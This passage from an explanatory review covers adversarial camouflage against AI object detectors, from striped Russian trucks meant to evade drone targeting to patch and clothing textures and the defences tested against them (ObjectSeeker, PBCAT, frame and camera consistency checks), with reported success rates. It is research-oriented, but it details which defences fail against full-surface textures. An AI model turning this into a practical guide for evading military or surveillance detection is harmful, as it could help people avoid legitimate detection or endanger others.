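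Even a large effect on the detector might not protect a truck, because people are still involved in the attacks. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. An operator of the US-made Hornet drone reportedly selects a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies to it. The operator may overlook a striped truck that the AI fails to flag, but bright stripes are easy for a person to notice.

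Humphreys expects any particular design to work only briefly. The drones' developers could retrain the system on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint again. RFE/RL had already seen pictures of a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes.

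## Defences, and why those built for patches do not carry over

Most published defences were designed for patches, and many of them work only if the alteration is small and local. If an attacker controls only a small part of the image, a program can look for that part and erase it, mask it, or outweigh it with predictions from the rest of the image. Camouflage that covers an object's whole surface leaves these defences little or no unaltered surface to use.

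How well a defence works also depends on the attacker. It may stop a pattern only because the attacker optimised that pattern against an undefended detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises a new pattern against it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a patch defence, assumes that the attacker has the defence's code and data and knows every detail of how it runs.

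### Masking half the picture at a time

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, designed a defence that works with any existing detector. It assumes that the picture contains at most one patch, but doesn't need to know the patch's shape, size or position. For each picture, the program:

1. draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal intervals;
2. blanks out one side of each line and runs the detector on the other side, then swaps the sides, which makes 120 masked pictures;
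3. runs the detector on the full picture;
4. deletes a box found in a masked picture if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the full picture, because the two probably show the same object;
5. merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and adds them to the boxes from the full picture.

Suppose a patch on a car's front door makes the detector miss the whole car. One of the vertical lines runs just to the rear of the patch. When the program blanks out everything on the patch's side of that line, the rear of the car remains visible without the patch, and the detector can find the car.

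The defence comes with a certificate, a proof that no patch of a given size can hide a particular object in a particular test picture. For every position the patch could take, the program checks only the masks that cover the whole patch. The attacker controls no pixels in those masked pictures, so the detector finds the same boxes in them whatever the patch looks like.

The attacker can still alter the result for the full picture, for example by creating a false box there so that step 4 deletes the correct one. But the false box then has to contain more than 60% of the correct box, so it usually covers part of the object too. The share of the object that some final box covers is always greater than

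(0.6 · *A* − *B*) / *C*

where *A* is the area of the box from the masked picture, *B* is the part of that area outside the true box, and *C* is the area of the true box. If the true box has 10,000 pixels and the detector finds the rear of the car with a box of 5,000, of which 500 lie outside the true box, the result is 0.25. Some final box therefore covers more than a quarter of the car. In the main tests, an object counts as certified if the program finds a box with a result above zero for every possible patch position.

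The guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers, but it covers a limited share of objects. With a square patch that fills 1% of the picture, one version of ObjectSeeker certified 68.0% of objects in a standard set of photographs when the patch was far from the object, 55.2% when it was close, and 22.5% when it was on the object. Without an attack, the defence lowered AP50 only from 93.9% to 92.6%. Its main drawback is computing time, since the detector runs 121 times per picture. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it can process 25 pictures per second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

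### Why the guarantee ends at a full texture

The certificate requires a mask that removes every pixel the attacker controls but leaves enough of the object to detect. On a fully wrapped car, a half-picture mask that removes all of the texture also removes the car. If any of the wrapped surface stays visible, the attacker can still affect the detector's result. Dividing the picture with more lines doesn't solve this, because even a mask cut exactly to the painted panels would leave only parts such as the windows, lights and wheels.

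The protection weakens well before the texture covers the whole object. Xiang and colleagues found that the share of objects the defence could certify fell steadily as a patch on the object grew. They also tested two patches, each filling 0.5% of the picture, with masks combined in pairs. When the patches could be on the object, the defence certified only 5.1% of objects in 200 test pictures.

Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object, because nobody could detect an object that is completely hidden. That is reasonable for a board held in front of a person, but a camouflaged car is still plainly visible to people. The certificate can't use this difference because it treats every altered pixel as containing no information.

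ObjectSeeker might still find a wrapped car if half of the texture fooled the detector less well than the whole. But AdvTexture would be a difficult case for this defence, because it was optimised so that any piece of the pattern works.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Other patch defences look for signs of a patch but offer no proof of robustness. LGS dampens areas where the colours change abruptly from pixel to pixel. Jedi fills in areas with unusually varied pixel values. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to recognise patches, and FNC limits unusually large values inside the detector.

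Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested FNC against larger patches. At the usual size, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of at least 53% with FNC, compared with 37.30% without it. This advantage disappeared when the attacker made the patch 1.5 times as wide and high, and optimised it against FNC. Against large patches made for the undefended detector, average precision stayed above 60%, so a test with only those patches would have missed the problem.

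The team then optimised textures for a shirt and trousers, without trying to make them look natural. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if no "person" box scored above 0.5 and overlapped the wearer by more than half, so a badly placed box also counted as a success. The table gives the success rates in per cent for the undefended detector and six of the nine defences. The last column is for clothes optimised jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC:

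| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 87.50 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 98.44 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 64.84 |

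The jointly optimised clothes succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences, although the team had optimised them against only two. The other seven therefore failed against an attack that was not adapted to them, and an attacker who did adapt to them would probably do at least as well.

Success rates with SAC or NAPGuard are exactly the same as with the undefended detector, which suggests that neither defence detected the clothing as a patch. In simulation, SAC also lowered average precision for people in harmless random patterns from 88.52% to 48.46%, probably because it mistook parts of their clothes for patches and erased them.

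### Adversarial training and PBCAT

Adversarial training doesn't have to locate the disturbance. While the detector is learning, the program alters the training pictures to cause errors and adjusts the detector's weights to correct them. As a formula, this is

minimise over *θ*: E[ max over *δ* of *L*( *f*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*), *y* ) ]

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the picture, *δ* for the alteration and *y* for the correct boxes and labels. Here the loss *L* is high when the detector is wrong. The limits on *δ* determine which attacks the detector learns to resist.

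The adversarially trained detector in the table had learned only from changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range, spread over the whole picture. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combine such faint changes with stronger local ones. To make a training picture, their program:

1. picks a random position for a square within an object's box, usually near the centre, and does this for about half of the objects;
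2. divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changing the pixels would affect the loss most;
3. changes the colours in those 32 squares by up to 64/255, in the direction that raises the loss;
4. adds a change of up to 4/255 to every pixel in the picture.

For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, the large square is about 89 pixels wide. The 32 small squares together cover about 13% of the box. A single gradient calculation provides both the next alteration and the update to the detector's weights, which saves much of the computation that adversarial training usually needs.

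Larger patches made the training less effective, so the program doesn't use a strong pattern over the whole object. In one comparison, doubling the square's width lowered AP50 against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that strong changes over a large area destroy too much of the information the detector needs to learn.

They tested Faster R-CNN with adaptive attacks on every defence. These are the AP50 results for people, in per cent (higher is better for the defender):

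| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, patch | Rendered people, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the patch defences without adversarial training exceeded 6.0% AP50 against either AdvTexture or AdvCaT. Training only on small patches also failed, with 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT. Adding faint changes to the training raised these figures to 24.9% and 19.5%, still below the results for training on faint changes alone. Most of PBCAT's gain on textures came from choosing the most sensitive small squares. Choosing them at random lowered AP50 against AdvTexture to 14.2%.

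The benefit also varied between detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS reached 55.1% against AdvTexture but only 26.0% against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR reached 16.8% and 56.8%.

The defence appears to reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. AP50 for people in unaltered photographs fell by 0.8 points, and for rendered people it rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight general loss of accuracy, but they give figures without an attack only for people, not for the other 79 kinds of object in the training set. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version that used only faint changes.

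PBCAT has not been tested against the strongest clothing texture described here. The detector trained on faint changes, apparently the same model in both studies, had an AP50 of 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT, but only 5.97% against the adaptive texture that Zhang and colleagues optimised. AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like military camouflage, whereas the adaptive texture could take almost any form. PBCAT might therefore also do much worse against a less restricted pattern.

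The physical evidence is weaker still. Li and colleagues' detector found the wearers in most frames of four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, but those clothes were not made to fool PBCAT. The team argues that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack, but clothes made for the adversarially trained detector still fooled it in 76.56% of frames.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a defence that decomposes the image. Its digital tests use adaptive attacks and include both clothing textures. They also cover YOLOv8, whereas Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because no suitable pretrained network was available. The paper reports complete success on videos of real adversarial clothes, but those clothes were made to fool an undefended Faster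 R-CNN. Adversarial training alone also did very well on the videos, so they are little help in comparing it with the combined defence.

These tests all involve detecting people. There seems to be no published adaptive test of a defence against a fully camouflaged vehicle, so we don't know whether PBCAT would protect a detector from a texture like *RAUCA*'s.

### Retraining on known patterns

A defender can add photographs of a known camouflage pattern to the training data, but an attacker can then optimise a new pattern against the retrained detector.

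The clothing experiment shows how much a new pattern can matter, although its adversarially trained detector had learned from faint changes to images, not photographs of clothes. The percentages match whole numbers out of 128, so they are probably based on 128 frames. If so, clothes made for the undefended detector hid the wearer in 7 frames, while clothes made for the trained detector hid them in 98.

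AD-YOLO, which trains a detector to recognise patches, also did poorly in the adaptive tests by Li and colleagues. It raised AP50 against patches only from 37.3% to 39.0%, and its AP50 was 0.5% or less against both textures.

Retraining can still be useful because the attacker then needs access to the new detector, or a good substitute, and has to make new clothes or another wrap. But *Fight Fire with Fire* points out that rebuilding and redeploying a mature model is expensive.

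Training on a wide range of patterns may give longer-lasting protection than training on a few known ones. For example, training a LiDAR detector on random rooftop shapes protected it considerably, even against newly optimised shapes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to generate patterns from a fixed set of colours by moving the points that determine where each patch of colour lies. It suggests that these patterns could inform adversarial training or additions to the training data, but this may not stop an attacker who adapts to the defence.

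### Comparing frames and cameras

A detector that finds a car in one frame and misses it in the next has probably made a mistake. Tracking software already allows for this by keeping an object for a set number of frames after the last detection. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) builds on this with a check that reports an attack only if the disturbance lasts longer than that number of frames. Its experiments inserted digitally altered frames into driving videos, so they didn't test painted objects.

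*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the detector's output across frames and starts a second stage of defence if the output changes suddenly. This suits a patch that enters the picture and makes objects disappear. A wrapped car is already camouflaged when it comes into view, so if the detector never finds it, there is no sudden change to trigger the second stage.

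Attackers can also optimise against defences that compare frames. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) designs shirts, trousers and hats to keep a detector's confidence low throughout a walking sequence instead of in separate frames. Clothes that work more consistently leave these defences fewer differences between frames to detect.

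Detectors that process several frames together are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) attacked such networks with full access to their weights and fooled them by altering only some of the frames. Adversarial training helped the networks withstand patches and faint noise, but the study did not test full textures.

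Viewing from several angles may help more, because few textures work equally well from every side. Zhang and colleagues found that most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera. From the front, the jointly optimised clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames whatever the defence. A second camera at right angles to the first could therefore detect someone the first misses. But this may not be reliable, since the wrapped Audi's texture was optimised against a system with six cameras.

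*AD²* (2026) trains a network to look for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views and between successive moments. A texture that hides a car from all three cameras might not produce any inconsistencies. Tests of such checks against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the defence, are also fairly recent. *ADC* (2021), which attacks checks on whether the objects in a scene fit together, describes itself as the first adaptive attack on consistency checks in object detection.

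### Training on outlines

Another approach is to make the detector rely more on an object's outline than on its surface. A developer could repaint the cars in the training pictures with many random textures and keep the labels the same. Colour and pattern would then be poor clues, while the outline, windows and wheels would remain useful. This defence doesn't require the disturbance to be confined to a small area.

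Paint can't change a car's outline, but it can make the outline harder to see. Colours that match the background reduce the contrast along the edge of the body, and strong lines across a door can create false edges. Someone who can change the car's shape could alter the outline directly.

Training on random textures would probably prepare a detector for unusual paint, such as the stripes on the Russian trucks. Optimised textures are a harder test, because the attacker can search for whatever surface cues the detector still uses. None of the experiments described here optimises a new full texture against a detector trained on random ones, so they don't show how much protection this training would give.
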